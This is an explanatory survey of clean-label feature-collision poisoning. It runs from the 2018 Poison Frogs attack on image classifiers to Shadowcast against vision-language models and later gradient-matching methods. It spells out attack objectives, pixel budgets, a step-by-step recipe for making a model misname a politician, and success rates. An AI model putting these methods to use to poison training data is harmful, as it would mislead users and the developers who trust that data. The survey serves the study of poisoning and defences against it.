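# Feature-collision image poisons in vision-language models: how they work and why reviewers miss them

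## How a vision-language model can learn the wrong thing from a truthful caption

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. Developers train these models on images paired with captions or with questions and answers, and they gather much of this data from the web or from outside contributors. Anyone who can add examples to the data has some influence over the model. In data poisoning, an attacker uses that influence to make the model commit a mistake the attacker has chosen.

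Feature collision is a kind of data poisoning in which the planted examples look correct. The attacker alters a photograph so slightly that people still see the same subject, but the part of the model that processes images produces almost the same output as it would for a photograph of something else. The caption truthfully describes what people see. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) introduced the technique against image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) applied it to vision-language models, which can then give a wrong name or a whole misleading description.

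### From photograph to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model that joins an existing image network to an existing language network with a small connecting piece. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) still describes this three-part layout as the prevalent one. Suppose a user gives LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of Donald Trump and asks who it shows.

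The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into numbers. LLaVA-1.5 borrows its encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model whose training on image-caption pairs pushed the numbers for each image and its own caption closer together and those for mismatched pairs further apart. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, set the image size at 336 by 336 pixels, the highest resolution available for CLIP. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 24 by 24 squares and, as *Imp* (2024) explains, produces one list of numbers for each of the 576 squares. Each list has 1,024 entries, according to *OnceSelect* (2026). These numbers are the image's features. If two images have nearly equal features, the rest of the model treats them as nearly the same image.

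In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a two-layer network that converts each of the encoder's lists of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096, the length the language model uses to represent a word. The language model then receives the 576 converted lists and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes the answer piece by piece. If the encoder's output for a photograph of Joe Biden resembles its output for a photograph of Trump, neither the connector nor the language model can correct the mistake, because neither receives the photograph itself.

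### What training changes and what it leaves alone

After the networks are joined, the model still needs training to discuss a picture. For this, Liu and colleagues introduced visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on images paired with instructions and good answers. They had GPT-4 write 158,000 examples from captions and object positions, without giving it the images. In one example, the photograph shows people loading luggage into a car, the question is what challenges they face, and the answer is about fitting everything in.

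During tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the supplied answer more probable, given the image and the question. This probability is the product of p(wordᵢ | image, question, earlier words) over all the words of the answer. The algorithm trains the model to produce the answer from the image's features without checking whether the answer is true of the picture.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on the instruction data. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, meaning its weights kept the values they had in CLIP.

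Freezing the encoder saves computation, because each image's features need to be computed only once. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), for example, reports training a retrieval model (one that matches images to descriptions) from stored features of every training image. Because CLIP's weights are public, an attacker can also run the encoder on any image and get the features on which the victim's connector and language model will train, provided the victim does not first crop or compress the image. Xu and colleagues call this the grey-box setting, because the attacker needs only the encoder from the victim's model.

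A moving encoder makes the attack harder. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of a classifier retrain, the early layers changed until the poison's features fell back among those of its true class. A good deal therefore hangs on how many developers really freeze the encoder, and practice varies:

- Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, treat freezing as current practice and criticise it for leaving the encoder without robust defences.
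- *Byte Language Models* (2026), from October, follows what it calls the standard LLaVA recipe, with a frozen encoder in both stages.
- *ConvCue* (2026), from September, updates the model's original encoder in both of its stages.
- The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the connector, followed by three that train everything, on about 2.1 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of data).

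On accuracy alone, developers have little reason to prefer freezing the encoder or training it. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), one model averaged 61.9% across its tests with the encoder frozen throughout training and 62.7% with it frozen in only one of the three stages.

Qwen seems to be an exception to the frozen-encoder assumption only during the company's own training. Once the weights are public, other people tune them further. *Read Before You Use* (2026) did so with the encoder and connector frozen, to preserve the visual representations and save money. During that later training, Qwen's encoder is as fixed and as open to inspection as CLIP's. The assumption therefore fits the adaptation of open models much better than it fits training a large model from scratch.

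### The poison in four steps

Suppose an attacker wants a model to call Donald Trump "Joe Biden". Trump is the original concept, which the model will misidentify, and Biden is the destination concept, which it will name instead.

1. The attacker picks a photograph of Biden, the base image, and gives it a caption that names Biden.
2. The attacker changes the pixels slightly, until the encoder's features for the altered photograph nearly equal its features for a photograph of Trump, the target image. People looking at the altered photograph still see Biden.
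3. A developer trains on the altered photograph and its caption. The encoder passes on Trump-like features, the caption says Biden, and training adjusts the connector and the language model so that such features lead to the word "Biden".
4. Later a user uploads an ordinary photograph of Trump. Its features lie close to those in the poison, and the model answers "Joe Biden".

The attacker never has to touch the user's photograph, and never has to tell the developer anything false about what the poison shows.

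Each collision matches a single photograph of Trump, but users will upload others. Shafahi and colleagues could ignore this problem because they wanted their classifier to misclassify only one particular image. Xu and colleagues wanted the model to misidentify a whole concept, so they paired many photographs of Biden with many of Trump at random, which spreads the poisons over the range of features that photographs of Trump produce. Ordinary photographs of Biden still produce their own features, so the model can still identify him correctly. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which uses the same two politicians, makes correct identification of Biden an explicit part of the attacker's goal, presumably because people would soon notice a model that got both men wrong.

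The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of unaltered test images of the original concept that the poisoned model describes as the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues held back 200 photographs of each original concept for testing. For the photographs of Trump, they asked "Who is this person?" and counted a success when the answer mentioned Biden and did not mention Trump. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time once the training data held over 50 poisons. This rate should be compared with the unpoisoned model's rate, which can already be high. Another of their attacks aimed to make LLaVA-1.5 describe video games as good for physical health, but the model already did so for about half of the test images when trained on clean data alone.

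### Truthful captions and false ones

A cruder attack teaches the same association by adding an unaltered photograph of Trump, captioned "Joe Biden", to the training data. The encoder again extracts Trump's features, and training links them to Biden's name. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), Yang, He and colleagues attacked CLIP with mismatched pairs like this, such as pictures of aeroplanes with captions about sheep. *Nightshade* (2023), a study of poisons for image generators, acknowledges that model trainers can easily spot such pairs by eye or with software that scores how well a caption fits its image.

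Shafahi and colleagues coined the term "clean-label" for poisons that avoid this weakness by using the label, or here the caption, that a competent and honest person would give. A reviewer who compares the altered photograph with its caption finds Biden in both and has no reason to reject the pair. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on the same observation that pairs which look plausible individually can still redirect a model together.

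Clean labels also make the attack possible for more people. Shafahi and colleagues point out that someone could put altered images online and wait for a scraper to collect them. An honest annotator would then supply the label and unknowingly complete the poison. Xu and colleagues add a reason to use clean labels that is specific to instruction tuning. Developers usually hold this data to a higher standard than the bulk data used earlier in training, so mismatched pairs are less likely to get through.

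### How much the attacker may change

The second step makes two demands that pull against each other, and Xu and colleagues write them as one problem. With F for the encoder, the attacker looks for the poison image that solves

minimise ‖F(poison) − F(target)‖₂, subject to ‖poison − base‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first part is the distance between the two sets of features. The second is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes this kind of limit as the most an attacker may change any pixel value in any colour channel. Xu and colleagues set it at 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

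The limit applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker can change all 338,688 values in an image at LLaVA-1.5's resolution (336 × 336 pixels in three colours), each in whichever direction helps. Many tiny changes chosen together can shift the features a long way, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

The standard method for choosing the pixel changes is projected gradient descent. For each pixel value, the attacker's software calculates which direction would bring the image's features closer to the target's and moves the value a small step that way. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes, the software then pulls back any change that exceeds the budget (the "projection") and repeats the process.

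### Altering the training data or altering the question

Projected gradient descent is better known from a different attack, in which someone alters an input image to fool a trained model. Shafahi and colleagues call these evasion attacks. The same altered photograph could be used in either attack, but it would cause opposite errors. An unpoisoned model would tend to identify the altered photograph of Biden as Trump, because its features are Trump's. Adding that photograph to the training data with its true caption makes the model identify unaltered photographs of Trump as Biden.

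An evasion attack requires the attacker to control the model's input, which is often impossible. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the camera's picture. A poisoning attack requires only earlier access to the training data. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks at the time of use don't affect most people, because they ask harmless questions about unaltered images, whereas a poisoned model gives those same people wrong answers.

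In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model responds to a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, and must later add the trigger to an input image to set off the response. The feature-collision poisons described here need no trigger.

### One set of terms for several papers

Researchers don't use terms consistently, and the same word can have opposite meanings in different papers. "Target" is the most confusing example. Shafahi and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, use "target image" for an image of what the model will misread. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the target is also the image to match, but the "targeted class" is the class of the base image, which the classifier will wrongly report. Li and colleagues describe a "source-to-target association" in which the target is the model's wrong output.

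| Work | Base image: people see its content and the caption names it | Target image: the poison's features match its features |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | base instance | target instance |
| *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* | base example, from the "targeted class" | target |
| Xu and colleagues | image of the destination concept | image of the original concept |
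| *Nightshade* | natural image of the attacked concept | "anchor" image of the destination concept |

The last two rows put "destination" in opposite columns because the word refers to the model's output, and the two kinds of model work in opposite directions. In both attacks, training ties a word in the caption to features that belong to something else. A vision-language model turns images into text, so the error appears when a user supplies an image with those features. For example, a photograph of Trump produces the answer "Biden", who is the visible subject of the poison images. An image generator turns text into images, so the error appears when a user supplies the word. In the main example from *Nightshade*, the poisons are photographs of dogs with captions about dogs and the features of cats, so a request for a dog produces a cat, the hidden subject of the poison images.

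## Poison Frogs: the first feature collisions, against image classifiers in 2018

In the spring of 2018, Shafahi and colleagues combined two earlier ideas by matching images' features in order to poison a classifier. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had altered photographs until a classifier's features for them matched its features for unrelated photographs. They let each colour value change by at most 10 steps out of 255. In 95% of 100 random pairs, the classifier then gave the altered photograph the other photograph's class. They were studying how networks represent images and did not poison any training data. In 2017 Koh and Liang, using a different calculation, made a classifier misclassify a chosen test image by slightly altering correctly labelled training images.

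*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) credits Shafahi and colleagues with the first clean-label poisoning attack, which is slightly generous because Koh and Liang's attack came earlier. So did StingRay, which Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues described in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) a few weeks before Poison Frogs. StingRay also alters correctly labelled images until their features approach the target's, and two of its inventors worked on Poison Frogs. In the StingRay tests, however, poisons made up between an eighth and all of each batch, the small group of images from which a network computes one training update. Shafahi and colleagues needed no control over the batches and poisoned about 0.1% of the data or less. In the reviews published with Poison Frogs by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted it, one reviewer complained about the overlap with StingRay. Later work nevertheless took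 the name "feature collision" and the standard formula from Shafahi and colleagues.

### The objective

An image classifier has many layers that turn a picture into features and a last layer that turns the features into a class. Write f for everything except the last layer. It does the job that the vision encoder does in a vision-language model. With t for the target image and b for the base image, the poison is the image x that solves

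minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂².

The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target. Minimizing this term alone would not help the attacker, because the target photograph itself reduces it to zero, and an honest labeller would give that photograph its true class. The second term is the squared distance in pixels between x and the base image. It keeps the poison looking like the base, so that the labeller gives it the base's class.

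The number β sets how much weight the method gives to staying close to the base image relative to matching the target's features. With a large β, the poison hardly differs from the base image but its features may stay far from the target's, while reducing β brings the features closer but may make the picture look tampered with. The published algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels a little to bring the features closer to the target's, then takes a weighted average of the result and the base image.

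Penalizing the total change is a softer constraint than the cap per pixel value that Xu and colleagues later used, because some pixels can change a lot if the rest change little. One of the NIPS reviewers warned that people might notice the change even when the total is small.

### Why small changes can add up: a toy example

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the existence of such poisons to the complexity and nonlinearity of f. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had argued earlier, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that neither is needed, because even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

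Take an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a single feature that is a weighted sum of them. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.03, which is slightly less than 8/255. Each pixel then adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the feature, always in the same direction, and the total shift is

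10,000 × 0.0003 = 3.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.03, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. A sum of n such random terms is typically about √n times as large as one term, so the shift is about 100 × 0.0003 = 0.03. The chosen change moves the feature a hundred times as far, even though both change every pixel by exactly the same amount.

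Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of the shift as ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With four times as many pixels, the attacker could move the feature by 12, while the random shift would double to 0.06.

A shift of 3 is large if the feature varies much less than that between ordinary photographs. If pixel values varied independently with a typical deviation of 0.25, the feature would typically vary by 0.25 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.25, and a shift of 3 would be twelve times that. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike, so a feature that sums over whole regions varies by more than 0.25 and is harder to push outside its usual range. For a linear classifier, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small changes can flip the answer when the image's score is small compared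 with the size of the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that training on images with random noise does little to protect a classifier against deliberately chosen perturbations. Their classifier of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of images with chosen perturbations. Training it on randomly perturbed digits lowered this only to 86.2%, while adversarial training, which uses digits with chosen perturbations and correct labels, lowered it to 17.9%.

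The toy example has only one feature, whereas a collision has to match thousands with a single set of pixel changes, and a change that helps match one feature will rarely help match the others. The example is also linear, unlike real networks. Sabour and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the network with its best linear approximation around the starting image. Using the approximation, they never brought the features closer to the target's than 80% of the original distance. Using the real network, with a limit of 10 steps out of 255, they reduced the distance to about 12% on average at a late layer. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that networks behave less linearly in the directions attackers choose than in random ones.

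So Shafahi and colleagues seem to have been right about nonlinearity, at least for collisions. The toy model explains why having many pixels helps the attacker, but not how close the match can get or where the weights come from. Later experiments addressed the question about weights by studying non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that small pixel changes can reverse.

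### Retraining only the last layer

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from fish, and the attacker wants it to call a particular fish a dog. The last layer computes a score, w · f(x) + c, from the image's features f(x), a list of weights w and a constant c. The classifier labels the image "dog" if the score is positive and "fish" if it is negative. The feature vectors that score zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to w.

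The attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make a poison p that has the features of the fish, so before retraining the classifier gives both a negative score. When a developer retrains only the last layer, with the poison labelled "dog", the poison's features can't change. Training can correct its negative score only by changing w and c, which turns and shifts the boundary until the poison lies on the dog side.

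The scores of the fish and the poison differ by w · (f(t) − f(p)), which cannot exceed the length of w multiplied by the distance between their features. If the poison is on the dog side by more than this, the fish must be there too. The fish photograph is not in the training data, so training does not correct the error. If the collision is poor, the boundary can pass between the fish and the poison, and the attack fails.

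Shafahi and colleagues tried this on Inception-v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, with 900 dog and 900 fish images as training data. They targeted 1,099 test photographs one at a time. For each target, they made a single poison, added it to the 1,800 clean images and retrained the last layer from random weights. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Overall test accuracy was 99.5% before poisoning and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by at most 0.4.

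The direction of w turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. Accuracy fell very little, probably because the feature space has 2,048 dimensions, so the boundary can turn in many directions along which ordinary dogs and fish barely vary.

Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task, while capping the change to each pixel at 2 steps out of 255. A NIPS reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because Shafahi and colleagues had used no cap. Shafahi and colleagues also ran their attack under Koh and Liang's cap, and it still succeeded every time.

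The perfect score depended as much on the task as on the attack. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including one dog image whose features lay among those of the fish. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% success is not generally possible. They repeated the test with cats as a third class and again succeeded on all 100 targets, but the extra class tripled the number of weights while adding only 900 images, so the layer still had far more weights than examples. Neither test covered the harder case, in which examples outnumber weights.

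When one poisoned image is enough, the attacker needs very little access. The University of Maryland's project page, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), describes a hypothetical company that asks its employees for photographs to train a face recognition system. One employee submits a poisoned portrait under her own name and gains some control over whom the system recognises.

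### Training the whole network

In their second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They started from a trained network and continued training every layer on data that included the poison.

A single poison image failed because retraining undid the collision. A frog image that had overlapped with an aeroplane image in feature space moved back among the other frog images, while the aeroplane image and the decision boundary barely shifted.

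The poison's pixels are still nearly all those of a frog. It resembles an aeroplane only because the early layers overreact to a faint pattern. Retraining on the correctly labelled poison can change those layers so that they stop responding to the pattern. In the toy example, training would adjust the weights of ±0.01 until the attacker's changes no longer added up to 3. Shafahi and colleagues note that this resembles adversarial training, since training on the poison in effect makes the model more resistant to the attacker's own perturbation.

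They got around this with two additions. Before optimising each poison, they blended the target photograph into the base image at 30% opacity:

new base = 0.3 × target + 0.7 × base.

The poison now contains traces of the target's shapes and colours. Training can less easily make the early layers filter these out, because those layers also use them to recognise the target. Poison Frogs also used 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, so that the network would have to learn features that separate all of them from the target at once.

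With 50 poisons, the network called the chosen bird a dog in about 60% of trials. Each number of poisons was tested in only 30 trials, so the standard error is roughly nine percentage points. Success rose with the number of poisons and fell when the overlay was fainter. Unusual targets were easier to attack. Poisoned frogs worked 70% of the time against the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with least confidence, compared with 53% for aeroplanes picked at random.

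These attacks succeeded in a different way from those on Inception-v3. The boundary again moved by only a fraction of a degree. Instead, the target's features drifted into the base class together with those of the poisons.

Shafahi and colleagues tested on one target aeroplane whether the attack needed all its parts. It failed when they removed either the overlay or the feature matching, and when they made all 50 poisons from the same frog. They again attribute this last failure to adversarial training.

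A 30% overlay can change a pixel value by as much as 76 steps out of 255, more than nine times the limit of 8 that Xu and colleagues later set. Shafahi and colleagues judged that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still label the images "frog", and that the overlay became noticeable at 50%. They showed sample images as support but did not test labellers, and they conceded that some of the frogs did not look clean.

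One NIPS reviewer objected that the two experiments used different networks and different photographs, so the gap between 100% and 60% might not come from the frozen layers. The reviewer wanted both kinds of training compared on CIFAR-10 and called the paper's conclusions on this point too speculative. StingRay made the frozen-layer explanation less certain, because it had updated every layer and reported success without an overlay, though with far more poison in each batch.

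### What later tests confirmed

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt the whole-network experiment with 50 poisons, the 30% overlay and randomly chosen classes. The attack succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, well above the original rate. They then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues | Attack success rate |
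|---|---|
| Original set-up, rebuilt | 92% |
| Network pre-trained with a more common optimiser and with randomly cropped and flipped images | 51% |
| Pixel changes capped at 8/255 | 7% |
| Target photograph mirrored at test time | 7% |
| ResNet-18, a more widely used network, in place of the small AlexNet | 4% |

The drop to 7% under the cap suggests that the attack on a fully trainable network relied heavily on the overlay, because a cap of 8/255 rules out nearly all of it. Some of the uncapped poisons were plainly visible, including a picture of a cat that became unrecognisable. The mirrored photograph matters more for vision-language models. If flipping the target left to right is enough to defeat the attack, Xu and colleagues had good reason to match many photographs of Trump instead of one.

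Schwarzschild and colleagues also made something close to the comparison the reviewer had asked for. They capped all changes at 8/255 and poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials against a frozen encoder they had trained on other data, but in only 1.3% against networks trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, the rates were 49% and 4%. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports that feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, regardless of the number of poisons.

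Training from scratch is a harsher test than the retraining in Poison Frogs because the attacker has no finished encoder to target. Even so, the results on the same photographs point in the same direction, and the original explanation now looks sound. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) go further in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, writing that the attack fails once the encoder changes. That claim is too strong given the 60% and 92% above, but it fits the capped attacks well enough.

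A 22% success rate is also far below certain success with a single poison. When Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisons against the frozen encoder from 25 to 250, in a training set of 2,500 images, the success rate reached 93%. Researchers still use the attack to test new defences. *SAGE* (2026) tests a method for cleaning training data against 500 feature-collision poisons on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes capped at 8, 16 or 22 steps out of 255.

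In the SAGE tests, as in Poison Frogs, the attacker knows which encoder the victim will use. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success fell from 22% to 7% when the victim's frozen encoder was not the one the attacker had used to make the poisons. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* set out to remove this dependence on knowing the victim's encoder.

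## Convex Polytope and its successors: when the attacker does not know the encoder

Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify equally well and still produce quite different features, because each starts from its own random weights. A feature collision exploits the weights of one network. In the earlier toy example, pixel changes chosen for one network's weights would act like random changes on a network with unrelated weights.

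Real networks trained on similar data have more in common than that, but a collision still transfers poorly between them. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) tested collision poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues had published. The success rate fell from 22% to 6% when the victim's encoder had different weights from the attacker's, even though the two had the same design.

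An attacker who does not know the victim's encoder can train several substitute networks and look for an image that collides with the target in all of them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. They found that traces of the target start to show in the poison, because each substitute network adds hundreds or thousands of features for it to match. When they made photographs of hooks match a photograph of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. The collisions also often failed in networks outside the substitute set.

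### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues loosened the collision condition in an attack called Convex Polytope, which places several poisons around the target in feature space rather than placing each one on top of it. The attack tries to put the target inside the poisons' convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their features with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For three points on a plane, the convex hull is the triangle between them.

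Suppose an encoder gives only two features per image, and the attacker wants a frog classified as a ship. Three poisoned ships lie at A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (3, 6), and the frog lies at (3, 3). The frog is a weighted average of the ships:

(3, 3) = ¼A + ¼B + ½C.

A linear classifier classifies an image with features z as a ship if its score, w · z + c, is positive. Because the three weights add up to 1, the frog's score is the same weighted average of the ships' scores. If training gives A, B and C scores of 1, 3 and 2, the frog scores ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2, so it is also classified as a ship. Any w and c that give all three ships positive scores also give the frog a positive score. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the ship score minus the score of each other class.

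The guarantee fails outside the triangle. If the frog were at (3, 7), a horizontal line at height 6.5 would separate it from all three ships. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in general, the target lies in the convex hull of the poisons if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label also gives the target that label.

All three ships are at least 3 units from the frog, so the attack does not need a collision. It also leaves some room for error. If the victim's encoder placed the frog at (3.5, 2) and the ships did not move, the frog would still be inside the triangle. A single poison at (3, 3) would no longer coincide with the frog, and a boundary could pass between them.

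With φᵢ for the i-th substitute network, t for the target and pⱼ for the poisons, the attacker solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²,

where the weights cᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1 in each network, and each poison stays within the perturbation budget. Dividing by the size of the target's features keeps one network from dominating the sum. The weights can differ between networks, so the target may lie in a different part of the hull in each.

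The guarantee is weaker in practice than the triangle makes it look. Zhu and colleagues used five poisons, whose hull has at most four dimensions, while the feature space has hundreds. In an unfamiliar encoder, the target will therefore almost never lie exactly inside the hull. Their practical argument is that if the attack succeeds whenever the target is close enough to the hull, the region around a whole hull is easier to hit than the region around a single poison because it is larger.

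In Zhu and colleagues' main test, each victim network had a frozen encoder trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and a last layer trained on 500 other images, five of which were poisoned ships. They made the poisons with 18 substitute networks of six designs and targeted 50 frog images one at a time. Two of the eight victim networks had designs absent from the substitute set. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any victim, while Convex Polytope's success rate was near or above 50% against most of them.

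The changes to these poisons could be visible. Each pixel value could change by up to 25.5 steps out of 255, about three times the limit of 8 common in later work, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show an aeroplane poison covered in obvious noise. They also object that Zhu and colleagues compared two attacks with different kinds of limit on the pixel changes. But Convex Polytope did not depend on the large limit. When Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt it against a known encoder and cut the limit to 8, success fell only from 88% to 80%. Success fell to 16% when the victim used a different network design.

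A hull in the last layer's features almost never worked against victims that retrained every layer of the encoder. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in the features of several layers at once, which raised success above 60% for victims whose designs were among the substitutes. GoogLeNet, which differed more from the substitutes, remained hard to poison.

### Bullseye Polytope: putting the target in the middle

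The Convex Polytope objective reaches zero as soon as the target enters the hull, so it does not push the target further in. In the triangle, a frog at (3, 0.3) satisfies the objective but is only 0.3 from an edge, and a small difference between encoders could put it outside. A frog at the centre, (3, 2), is about 1.8 from the nearest edge.

Aghakhani and colleagues fixed this by giving all k poisons the same weight, 1/k. Their attack makes the average of the poisons' features match the target's:

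minimise Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

Individual poisons can still lie far from the target as long as their offsets from it cancel out. Zhu and colleagues had mentioned equal weights in passing but treated them as equivalent to feature collision, which is stricter because it brings every poison to the target.

Aghakhani and colleagues compared equal weights with nine other fixed sets to check that centring caused the improvement. Success generally rose as the weights became more even, especially against unfamiliar designs. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the calculation. With a frozen encoder, 4,000 rounds of optimisation for five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002.

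How much Bullseye Polytope improved on Convex Polytope's success rate depended on how the victim trained the model. With a frozen encoder, the best versions of Bullseye Polytope did better by 7 or 8 percentage points on average. When the victim retrained every layer, the basic version did better by 18 points and a slower version by nearly 27.

Both attacks still relied on knowing the victim encoder's training data. In the tests above, the attacker had trained the substitute networks on the same images as the victim. When the two training sets shared no images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring the target barely helped.

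Aghakhani and colleagues also moved from targeting one photograph towards targeting an object. Using pictures of cars taken from all sides, they matched the poisons' average features to the average features of several views of one car. With five views and a frozen encoder, the attack succeeded on about half of the views left out of that average. This was over 16 percentage points more than with a single view, using the same number of poisons. Several views of one car still cover much less than a concept such as "car", which includes different objects in different surroundings.

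### Choosing poisons by their effect on training

Feature collision and its successors assume that if the attacker arranges the features correctly, training will make the model misclassify the target. A rival approach calculates the effect on training directly. The attacker looks for pixel changes that, after the victim has trained on them, minimize the error on the target, measured against the wrong label. Solving this exactly would require a complete training run for every adjustment to the pixels, so researchers approximate it.

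Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, trained a network on the poisoned data for only two steps, calculated how each pixel had influenced the result for the target, and adjusted the pixels accordingly. They averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisons would not suit only one network at one stage.

MetaPoison first repeated the Poison Frogs experiment in which the victim continues training a whole network. It reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and needed no overlay of the target. Training moved the target across the boundary towards the poisons' class, although the poisons did not collide with the target in feature space or even lie among images of the target's class.

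MetaPoison also worked against networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps, in addition to a slight shift in colours. Huang and colleagues then uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its design. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the models misclassified the target as intended more than 15% of the time.

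The method does not depend on collision, so the model's wrong answer can differ from the class that people see in the poisons. In one test, the attackers altered other pictures of birds so that the model would stop recognising a particular bird as a bird. They succeeded in all 20 models, though they had to poison 10% of the training data.

### Witches' Brew: imitating a mislabelled image

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approximation. For any image and label, a network's gradient gives the direction in weight space that would increase its error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If attackers could add the target frog labelled "ship", its gradient would teach the network the mistake directly. Clean-label attackers can't do that, but they can alter correctly labelled ships until their combined gradient points the same way. This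 is gradient matching:

minimise 1 − cos(g(target, wrong label), Σⱼ g(poisonⱼ, true label)).

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is close to 1, training on the ships changes the weights roughly as training on the mislabelled frog would. Jian and Yang later adapted gradient matching to preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another.

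Geiping and colleagues proved that if the poisoned data's gradient stays sufficiently aligned with the false example's and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training reduces the error on the false label. But the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and the victim's weights change throughout training, so the alignment may not last. In a poisoned network they tracked, the average alignment did stay positive from start to finish.

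They compared the objectives on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned. On ResNet-18, with a budget of 16 steps, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, the Bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. On a smaller six-layer network with a budget of 32, the Bullseye objective reached 79% and feature collision 53%, so attacks through the features can work against training from scratch. Each percentage comes from only ten targets.

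Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million images. Poisoning 0.05% of them, with changes of at most 8 steps, fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of trials. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. Against Cloud AutoML, they raised the limit on changes to 32 steps, and the trained model ranked the wrong label first in one of five runs.

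Attacking several targets at once was much harder. With the share of poisoned images held at 1%, success fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. The targets were unrelated pictures, so the poisons had to be divided among them.

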